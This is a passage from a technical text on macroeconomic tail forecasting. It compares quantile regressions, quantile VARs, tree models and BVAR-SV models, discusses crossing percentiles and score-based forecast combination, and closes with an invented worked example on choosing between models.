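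A free shape also didn't produce well-calibrated tail forecasts. A test similar to the regression of outcomes on forecasts described earlier rejected the calibration of the 5th and 95th percentile forecasts for half to three-quarters of series. The share of outcomes outside the range between the two percentiles was acceptable for nearly half of the series, but a test that also requires these misses to be independent over time rejected the forecasts for more than 90 percent. The misses came in clusters, which suggests that the model was slow to adjust to volatile periods.

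The reason may be that the quantile VAR can widen its forecast only in response to last month's values of the target and the financial conditions index. GARCH and stochastic volatility models adjust the width of their forecasts according to how large recent errors have been. A quantile VAR could do the same if it included a measure of recent volatility as a predictor, but this would add another coefficient at every percentile.

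Adding one or two common factors from the 112 series did not significantly change the scores for 85 to 90 percent of series, and most of the improvements were in labour market series. The factors did reduce the clustering of misses, so some of the clustering may come from missing predictors. For the euro area, Korobilis and Schröder found larger benefits from a quantile model with factors shared across countries. Its short-run tail forecasts were more accurate than those of a factor model with normal errors.

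### Trees and Gaussian processes

The models so far are all linear in their predictors at each percentile. Trees and Gaussian processes drop that restriction, which could help in the lower tail if a small change in conditions can precede a large fall in output. But Chi and colleagues gained almost nothing from adding hidden layers to a linear network for US unemployment.

Boeck and colleagues test these models on a short sample of quarterly Italian data that begins at the end of 2000. The first forecasts use only 37 quarters for estimation. The models contain 6, 11 or 25 variables, and the benchmark is a BVAR-SV with 11. Because most series lack historical versions, all the forecasts use revised data.

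No richer model systematically beat that benchmark for growth, inflation, public debt or the budget balance. The 25-variable versions brought no gains. The six-variable BVAR-SV sometimes did markedly better than the 11-variable one at individual percentiles of growth, so even the benchmark may have been larger than necessary.

For growth two years ahead, trees and Gaussian processes improved the lower-tail CRPS by about 6 percent. They did worse than the benchmark on that score at shorter horizons and in forecasts of the whole distribution. They often improved the quantile score at both the 10th and 90th percentiles one and two years ahead. The lower-tail CRPS also depends on the middle of the distribution, where these models were weaker.

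A 6 percent gain is also small for such a sample. The 50 test quarters contain only 43 outcomes for forecasts made two years ahead, so about four should fall below a correct 10th percentile. The period includes the collapse of 2020, which could not have been predicted in 2018. A forecast that happened to have a lower 10th percentile for 2020 would have scored much better overall because of one or two quarters.

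For the budget balance, the nonlinear models' gains at longer horizons were in the upper tail, where outcomes are unexpectedly good, so they would have helped little for a finance ministry worried about large deficits. For inflation, linear models with drifting coefficients and six variables improved some quantile scores by 5 to 7 percent. Trees and Gaussian processes had slightly better central forecasts one and two years ahead but much worse ones for the next quarter.

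The nonlinear models had a clearer but shorter-lived advantage with monthly data. They forecast the lower tail of industrial production well one month ahead, but at longer horizons they performed almost the same as the benchmark, here a five-variable BVAR-SV. For consumer prices, this simple benchmark was usually significantly better. Its lead emerged after 2013, when Italian inflation stayed close to zero and the lower percentiles from many of the other models remained too high.

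A linear VAR was generally much worse without stochastic volatility, but trees and Gaussian processes gained little from adding it. Boeck and colleagues suggest that a flexible mean can absorb some of what would otherwise look like changing volatility. For example, if output falls sharply whenever stress is high, a linear model makes a run of large errors, while a tree may predict part of the fall. Comparing a tree model with a constant-variance linear model would therefore overstate the benefit of nonlinearity, because letting the linear model's variance change over time might provide much of the same improvement.

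Studies of US data are more favorable to tree-based models. Boeck and colleagues cite *Tail Forecasting with Multivariate Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (Clark, Huber and colleagues, 2023), which developed tree-based VARs, as evidence that these models forecast tail events and turbulent periods well. The US record is longer and contains more recessions, and a tree needs several similar episodes to learn what usually follows them. In Italy, the gaps between models opened mainly during the debt crisis, the pandemic and the inflation surge, which had few precedents in the data.

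### Sample length and the type of variable

Sample length probably explains part of the disagreement. By the earlier formulas, estimating three coefficients on 55 quarters raises the 10th-percentile score by about 8 percent with quantile regression and 3.5 percent with a normal regression. Those are roughly the conditions for the first US growth forecasts in 1985. With four coefficients and Surprenant's full estimation window of 400 months, the increases are 1.5 and 0.6 percent. Leaving the shape free therefore adds about 4.5 percentage points to the increase in the quarterly data but less than 1 in the monthly data, where even a small departure from normality can justify the freer shape.

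The type of variable seems to matter at least as much. For prices, a simple shape with a drifting variance did better in all three studies. Quantile regression lost in both tails of US inflation, most of the quantile VAR's clear defeats were on price series, and trees did poorly on monthly Italian inflation. Freer shapes did better on labour-market variables, where the quantile VAR had its best results and quantile regression scored better in the upper tail of US unemployment.

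This could be because the spread has different causes for different variables. The volatility of inflation changes slowly and can mostly be estimated from recent forecast errors. Unemployment can rise quickly after credit tightens, before large forecast errors have occurred, so a model that links the upper percentiles of unemployment directly to financial conditions can react sooner. The lower tail of growth behaves more like unemployment, which is consistent with quantile regression's better score at the 10th percentile one quarter ahead.

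## Choosing a specification when the rankings disagree

When models rank differently at different percentiles, a forecaster has to choose a percentile before choosing a model. The next steps are to drop models that score worse than a constant forecast at that percentile, compare the score gaps between the remaining models with the standard errors of those gaps, and check coverage. The forecaster can then use one model for the whole distribution, use a separate model for each percentile, or combine several models' forecasts.

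### Narrowing the field

The forecaster should choose the percentile based on the decision's possible losses, and write it down, along with the variable, horizon and test period, before computing any test scores. Ortiz and Rodrigo chose the penalties for their growth-at-risk benchmark on 92 quarters ending in 2007. They tested it on the 70 later quarters, which they did not use for any design choice. They kept the pandemic in the test and also reported their main results without it.

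Any model that fails to beat the unconditional quantile at the chosen percentile is ruled out, however well it does elsewhere. The unconditional quantile remains a candidate. An informative model can lose to it because of a steady bias, so a version of each model recalibrated on data from before the test period is also worth including.

To compare two of the remaining models, the forecaster needs the standard error of the difference between their scores. Both models usually do badly in the same quarters, so the standard errors of their separate scores would exaggerate the uncertainty about the difference. A difference of two standard errors is usually enough to decide. With a difference of one standard error and no other information, there is still about a 16 percent chance that the model with the worse score is better.

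Coverage comes last because some coverage failures are easy to repair. If 17 percent of outcomes fall below a 10th percentile forecast and the misses are spread over the whole period, lowering the forecast by a constant may be enough. If the misses all fall in recessions, a constant won't fix the problem because the model is missing something specific to recessions.

### One model for the whole distribution

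The first option is to choose one model using a score that emphasises the relevant tail, such as the quantile-weighted CRPS, and take every percentile from that model. Percentiles from one distribution are always in the right order, and the forecaster can use the same distribution to compute expected shortfall or the probability of negative growth. A BVAR-SV forecasts several variables jointly, so it can also estimate how likely low growth and high unemployment are to occur together.

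Choosing a single model by its tail-weighted score can fail because that score still depends partly on the middle of the distribution, so the winner may be mediocre at the percentile the user cares about. One safeguard is to require the winner's quantile score at that percentile to be within one standard error of the best. A single model may also apply the same shrinkage across the whole distribution, which is a poor fit for a variable whose predictors are informative in only one tail.

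### A separate model for each percentile

The second option is to choose the model, or at least the amount of shrinkage, separately for each percentile. In the unemployment forecasts of Chi and colleagues, for example, r = 0.1 was the single complexity index with the best average score across all seven percentiles in 1980–1999. From 2000 on, it improved the score at the 90th percentile by 11 percent, while the separately chosen r = 0.3 improved it by 25 percent. At the 75th percentile, the improvement was 0.1 percent with the single index and 12 percent with the separately chosen one. At the other five percentiles, the separate choice was also r = 0.1.

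But the advantage depends on the model. In the linear version of the network, r = 0.1 and r = 0.3 both improved the 90th percentile score by 21.5 percent, so choosing r separately would have made no difference there.

A forecaster can also vary the shrinkage across predictors. Ortiz and Rodrigo penalise the slopes on a large panel of series but not those on current growth and the financial conditions index. This avoids shrinking the coefficient on the predictor with the best-established signal in the lower tail.

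Separate estimation and tuning fail when there are too few outcomes to support them. When Carriero and colleagues added a few years of data to the sample from *Vulnerable Growth*, the slope on financial conditions at the 75th percentile moved from about −1 to about 0.1. It moved this much even though the regression had only three coefficients and the 75th percentile isn't far into the tail.

### Crossing and its repair

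Percentiles estimated as separate lines can also cross, because any two lines with different slopes meet somewhere. Suppose the 10th percentile of growth is −1 − 2x and the 25th is 1 − x, where x is an index of financial stress. The lines meet at x = −2. If stress falls to −3, the 10th percentile is 5 and the 25th is 4, but a distribution's 10th percentile can't be higher than its 25th.

Carriero and colleagues documented several cases in real-time US forecasts:

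- With market turbulence as the financial indicator, the 95th percentile of growth one quarter ahead fell below the 75th in two separate periods.
- In a model of the change in inflation over four quarters, the 75th and 95th percentiles crossed in the early years of the forecast sample.
- Around 2010, the 75th and 90th percentiles crossed or met in further estimates, as did the 10th and 25th.

Crossing in the upper tail can matter even to someone who cares about recessions. A bad 95th percentile can distort the skewed t-distribution that *Vulnerable Growth* fits to its percentiles, and with it the estimate of expected shortfall in the lower tail.

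The easiest repair is to sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and assign them to the percentiles in that order. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007) develops the statistical theory of this method, called rearrangement. *Improving Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* (2007) proves that sorting never increases the overall estimation error across the percentiles.

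Sorting also improves the total quantile score. If the forecast for level τ₁ is above the forecast for a higher level τ₂, swapping them lowers the sum of their two scores by

(τ₂ − τ₁) × (distance between the forecasts),

whatever the outcome. The reason is that both scores contain the same penalty for outcomes below the forecast, which cancels in the sum. Swapping the crossed 5th and 95th percentiles for late 2020, 13.5 and −2.1, would have lowered the sum of their scores by 0.9 × 15.6 = 14.0, from 14.8 to 0.8.

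The guarantee applies to the sum, so the score at a single percentile can still get worse. Sorting also doesn't fix the cause of the crossing. If noisy slopes made the curves cross in one quarter, they probably distorted the forecasts in other quarters too, including those where the curves didn't cross.

Joint estimation addresses the noise directly by linking the slopes at neighbouring percentiles. *Fused LASSO as Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2024) shows that preventing the percentiles from crossing itself shrinks neighbouring slopes toward each other. Its method adds a tuning parameter for the strength of this shrinkage. With no shrinkage, each percentile is a separate regression. If the shrinkage is strong enough to make all the slopes equal, the percentiles move in parallel and the model loses the effect that growth-at-risk models are meant to capture, which is that tight credit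 can widen the distribution.

Reducing crossing doesn't necessarily make forecasts of the lower tail more accurate. In *Joint Quantile Shrinkage* (2025), jointly estimated models consistently forecast better than separately estimated ones, and crossing almost disappeared from the fitted percentiles. For Carriero and colleagues, however, Bayesian shrinkage barely changed the forecasts of the 5th percentile, even though it made the percentiles move more closely together, which probably reduces crossing.

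### Combining forecasts by their scores

The third option is to average several models' forecasts of the same percentile. The quantile score is convex in the forecast, so the average forecast never scores worse than the models do on average. Averaging therefore protects against picking the worst model, and it can beat the best one if the models' errors partly offset.

Aastveit, ter Ellen and Mantoan (2024), in *Quantile combination*, proposed setting the weights separately for each percentile from past quantile scores. Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2022), in *Bayesian Multivariate Quantile Regression with alternative Time-varying Volatility Specifications*, use the same idea. Their weight for model k is

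wₖ = (sum of 1/QS for model k over past periods) / (the same sum over all models).

The formula can give a model too much weight for a single forecast that almost hits the outcome, because a score close to zero has a very large reciprocal. Suppose model A scores 0.30 in each of ten quarters, while model B scores 0.60 in nine and 0.01 in the tenth. A is much better on average, but B gets 78 percent of the weight because of one lucky quarter. Using the reciprocal of each model's average score instead would give A 64 percent.

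This may explain some odd results. Aastveit and colleagues combined nine quantile regressions for US growth, each with lagged growth and one other predictor. At the 10th percentile one quarter ahead, the final weight on the consumer sentiment model was 0.09 when they measured growth with the second GDP release and 0.79 when they used the latest data. With the latest data, no other model had a weight above 0.04. If the weights reflected average scores, the sentiment model's average would have to be less than a twentieth of any other model's. Such a large gap is implausible for regressions with so much in common, and a near hit is a likelier cause.

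The reported gains are large but hard to attribute to the weights. For growth one quarter ahead, the combination's CRPS was 59 percent lower than that of an equally weighted combination. But the equally weighted combination used linear models for the mean, so the comparison changes the models as well as the weights. In the main results, the weights at the 10th percentile ranged from 0.07 to 0.19, not far from the equal weight of 0.11. An equally weighted average of the same nine quantile regressions would be a fairer benchmark.

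Iacopini and colleagues forecast daily prices of oil, carbon permits, coal and gas in 2022 with the same three quantile VARs, which used constant volatility, stochastic volatility and GARCH. At the 10th and 90th percentiles, combining the models with time-varying weights beat the constant-volatility model by 6 to 27 percent, but the best single model beat the combination in all 16 cases. The combination was useful mainly as insurance against choosing a poor model. Stochastic volatility gave the best one-day forecasts for oil in both tails, but for coal it was always 6 to 10 percent worse than constant volatility.

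These figures may understate the benefit of averaging forecasts. The published formula for the combination averages the models' scores, although one would expect it to average their forecasts. If the results were computed with that formula, they omit any gain from the models' errors offsetting each other.

*Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2026) instead regresses outcomes on the models' forecasts of the same percentile, using a Bayesian version of quantile regression whose coefficients drift over time. The intercept can correct a bias the models share. The weights on the models' forecasts don't have to add up to one and can be negative, which lets one model's forecast correct another's. One version estimates the weights for each country separately, and another links the countries through a few common factors.

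They tested both on GDP growth in 18 countries from 2010 to 2023, combining three quantile regressions and a tree-based model. The table shows total CRPS relative to the tree-based model.

| Forecast | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest quantile regression | 1.034 | 0.796 |
| Combination, countries separate | 1.030 | 0.897 |
| Combination, countries linked | 0.925 | 0.757 |

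The linked version beats the simplest regression by 11 percent one quarter ahead and by 5 percent four quarters ahead. The separate version ties with that regression one quarter ahead and is 13 percent worse four quarters ahead. For the United States one quarter ahead, even the linked version does no better than the tree-based model on its own.

The separate version probably adapts too fast for the amount of data. Its settings discount past information by 15 percent each quarter, which leaves the equivalent of about seven quarters of data. On average, fewer than one of those seven outcomes should fall below the 10th percentile. Linking the countries provides more data for estimating the weights. It also helped in the pandemic, when the separate version lost its lead over most of the single models.

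Estimating weights introduces estimation error, just as estimating slopes does. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) combines 90 methods for stock returns, and optimising the weights for both measures requires estimating 178 weights. That study has 1,800 daily forecasts for the FTSE 100. A macroeconomist with 100 quarters of data would do better to start from equal weights and depart from them only for a good reason.

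One such reason is a persistent difference between the tails. *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution* (2026) combines a quantile VAR with a BVAR-SV. At longer horizons, roughly equal weights did best at the 90th percentile, while at the 10th the improvement came mainly from the quantile VAR. These weights are the best in hindsight, so a forecaster would still have to show that they work on later data. Weights that differ between percentiles can also make the combined forecasts cross, even if each model's own percentiles are in order, so the combined percentiles may need sorting.

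### An invented case

The following numbers are invented. An institution has tested three models' one-quarter-ahead growth forecasts over 100 quarters. The small model is a quantile regression on lagged growth and financial conditions. The medium model adds four predictors, with some shrinkage. The large model is a BVAR-SV with 25 variables. The figures in parentheses are standard errors of the difference from the small model.

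| Model | MAE | Score, 10th percentile | Score, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional quantile | 1.80 (0.06) | 0.46 (0.03) | 0.40 (0.02) |
| Small | 1.74 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 1.70 (0.05) | 0.36 (0.03) | 0.39 (0.02) |
| Large | 1.50 (0.08) | 0.44 (0.03) | 0.35 (0.02) |

A central bank worried about recession needs the 10th percentile forecast. All three models beat the constant there, though the large one only barely, and the large model is two standard errors worse than the small one. Outcomes fell below the 10th percentile forecast 17 percent of the time for the large model, 11 percent for the small one and 12 percent for the medium one. With 100 independent quarters, the standard error of coverage is 3 points, so only the large model's coverage is clearly off the 10 percent target. The bank can drop the large model, despite its much better MAE. The medium model's score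 is better than the small one's by 0.02, less than one standard error, so the bank can't choose between them on scores alone.

A budget office that loses equally from forecasts that are too high and too low needs a median forecast, so it can compare the models on MAE. The large model's MAE is 0.24 lower than the small model's, a difference of three standard errors, so the office should use the large model. Its weak forecasts of the 10th percentile don't matter for this purpose.

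If the two users need a single published forecast, the institution could take the median from the large model and the 10th percentile from the small or medium one. It would then have to check that the 10th percentile stays below the median, since percentiles from different models can cross.

### Whether to default to the simpler model

Many forecasters would give the central bank the small model because the medium one hasn't shown a significant improvement. A model with fewer slopes usually changes less when new data arrive, and its forecasts are easier to explain to a policy committee. It also leaves less room for selection error. If the institution tried several sets of four predictors and reported the best, part of the 0.02 gain is luck.

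The argument against this default is that it rarely selects a richer model. If the medium model really is better by 0.02 and the standard error is 0.03, a two-sided test at the 5 percent level will detect the difference only about one time in ten. The rule guards against switching to a worse model but will usually miss an improvement of this size. That is a strange balance for a bank that chose the 10th percentile because it fears one kind of error more than the other. A small gain in the adverse tail can also be worth a lot of money.

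The bank can put a price on the errors. Suppose each point by which growth falls short of the forecast 10th percentile costs $900 million, because the bank has prepared too little, and each point by which growth exceeds it costs $100 million in unnecessary precautions. A quantile score of 1 then corresponds to a loss of $1 billion, so the medium model's lead of 0.02 is worth $20 million a quarter, with a standard error of $30 million.

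The bank shouldn't take the $20 million at face value. Suppose it expected the two models to be equally good before the test, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for the true difference. The measured gap then gets a weight of

0.02² / (0.02² + 0.03²) = 0.31,

and the expected gain is about $6 million a quarter. If maintaining the extra data costs $1 million a quarter, the bank should choose the medium model, even though there is still about a 36 percent chance that it is the worse one. A company whose losses are a thousandth as large would expect to gain $6,000 a quarter from the same model and should keep the small one.

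The choice also depends on what the bank believed beforehand. If the four predictors contained no signal, estimating their coefficients without shrinkage on 160 quarters would raise the score at the 10th percentile by about 0.014. A bank that suspected they had no signal, and expected the medium model to be 0.01 worse, would now expect it to be slightly less than 0.001 worse and should stay with the small model. When the models' scores are close, the strongest argument for the simpler one is a specific reason to doubt that the added predictors matter at that percentile. For growth, one such reason is that the financial conditions index already contains much of the signal about the lower tail.

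A bank with no firm view can average the two models' 10th percentile forecasts. Because the quantile score is convex, the average would have scored no worse than 0.37 in the test, so the bank would give up at most 0.01 of the medium model's lead. It would still pay for the extra data, but the expense is minor at these prices.
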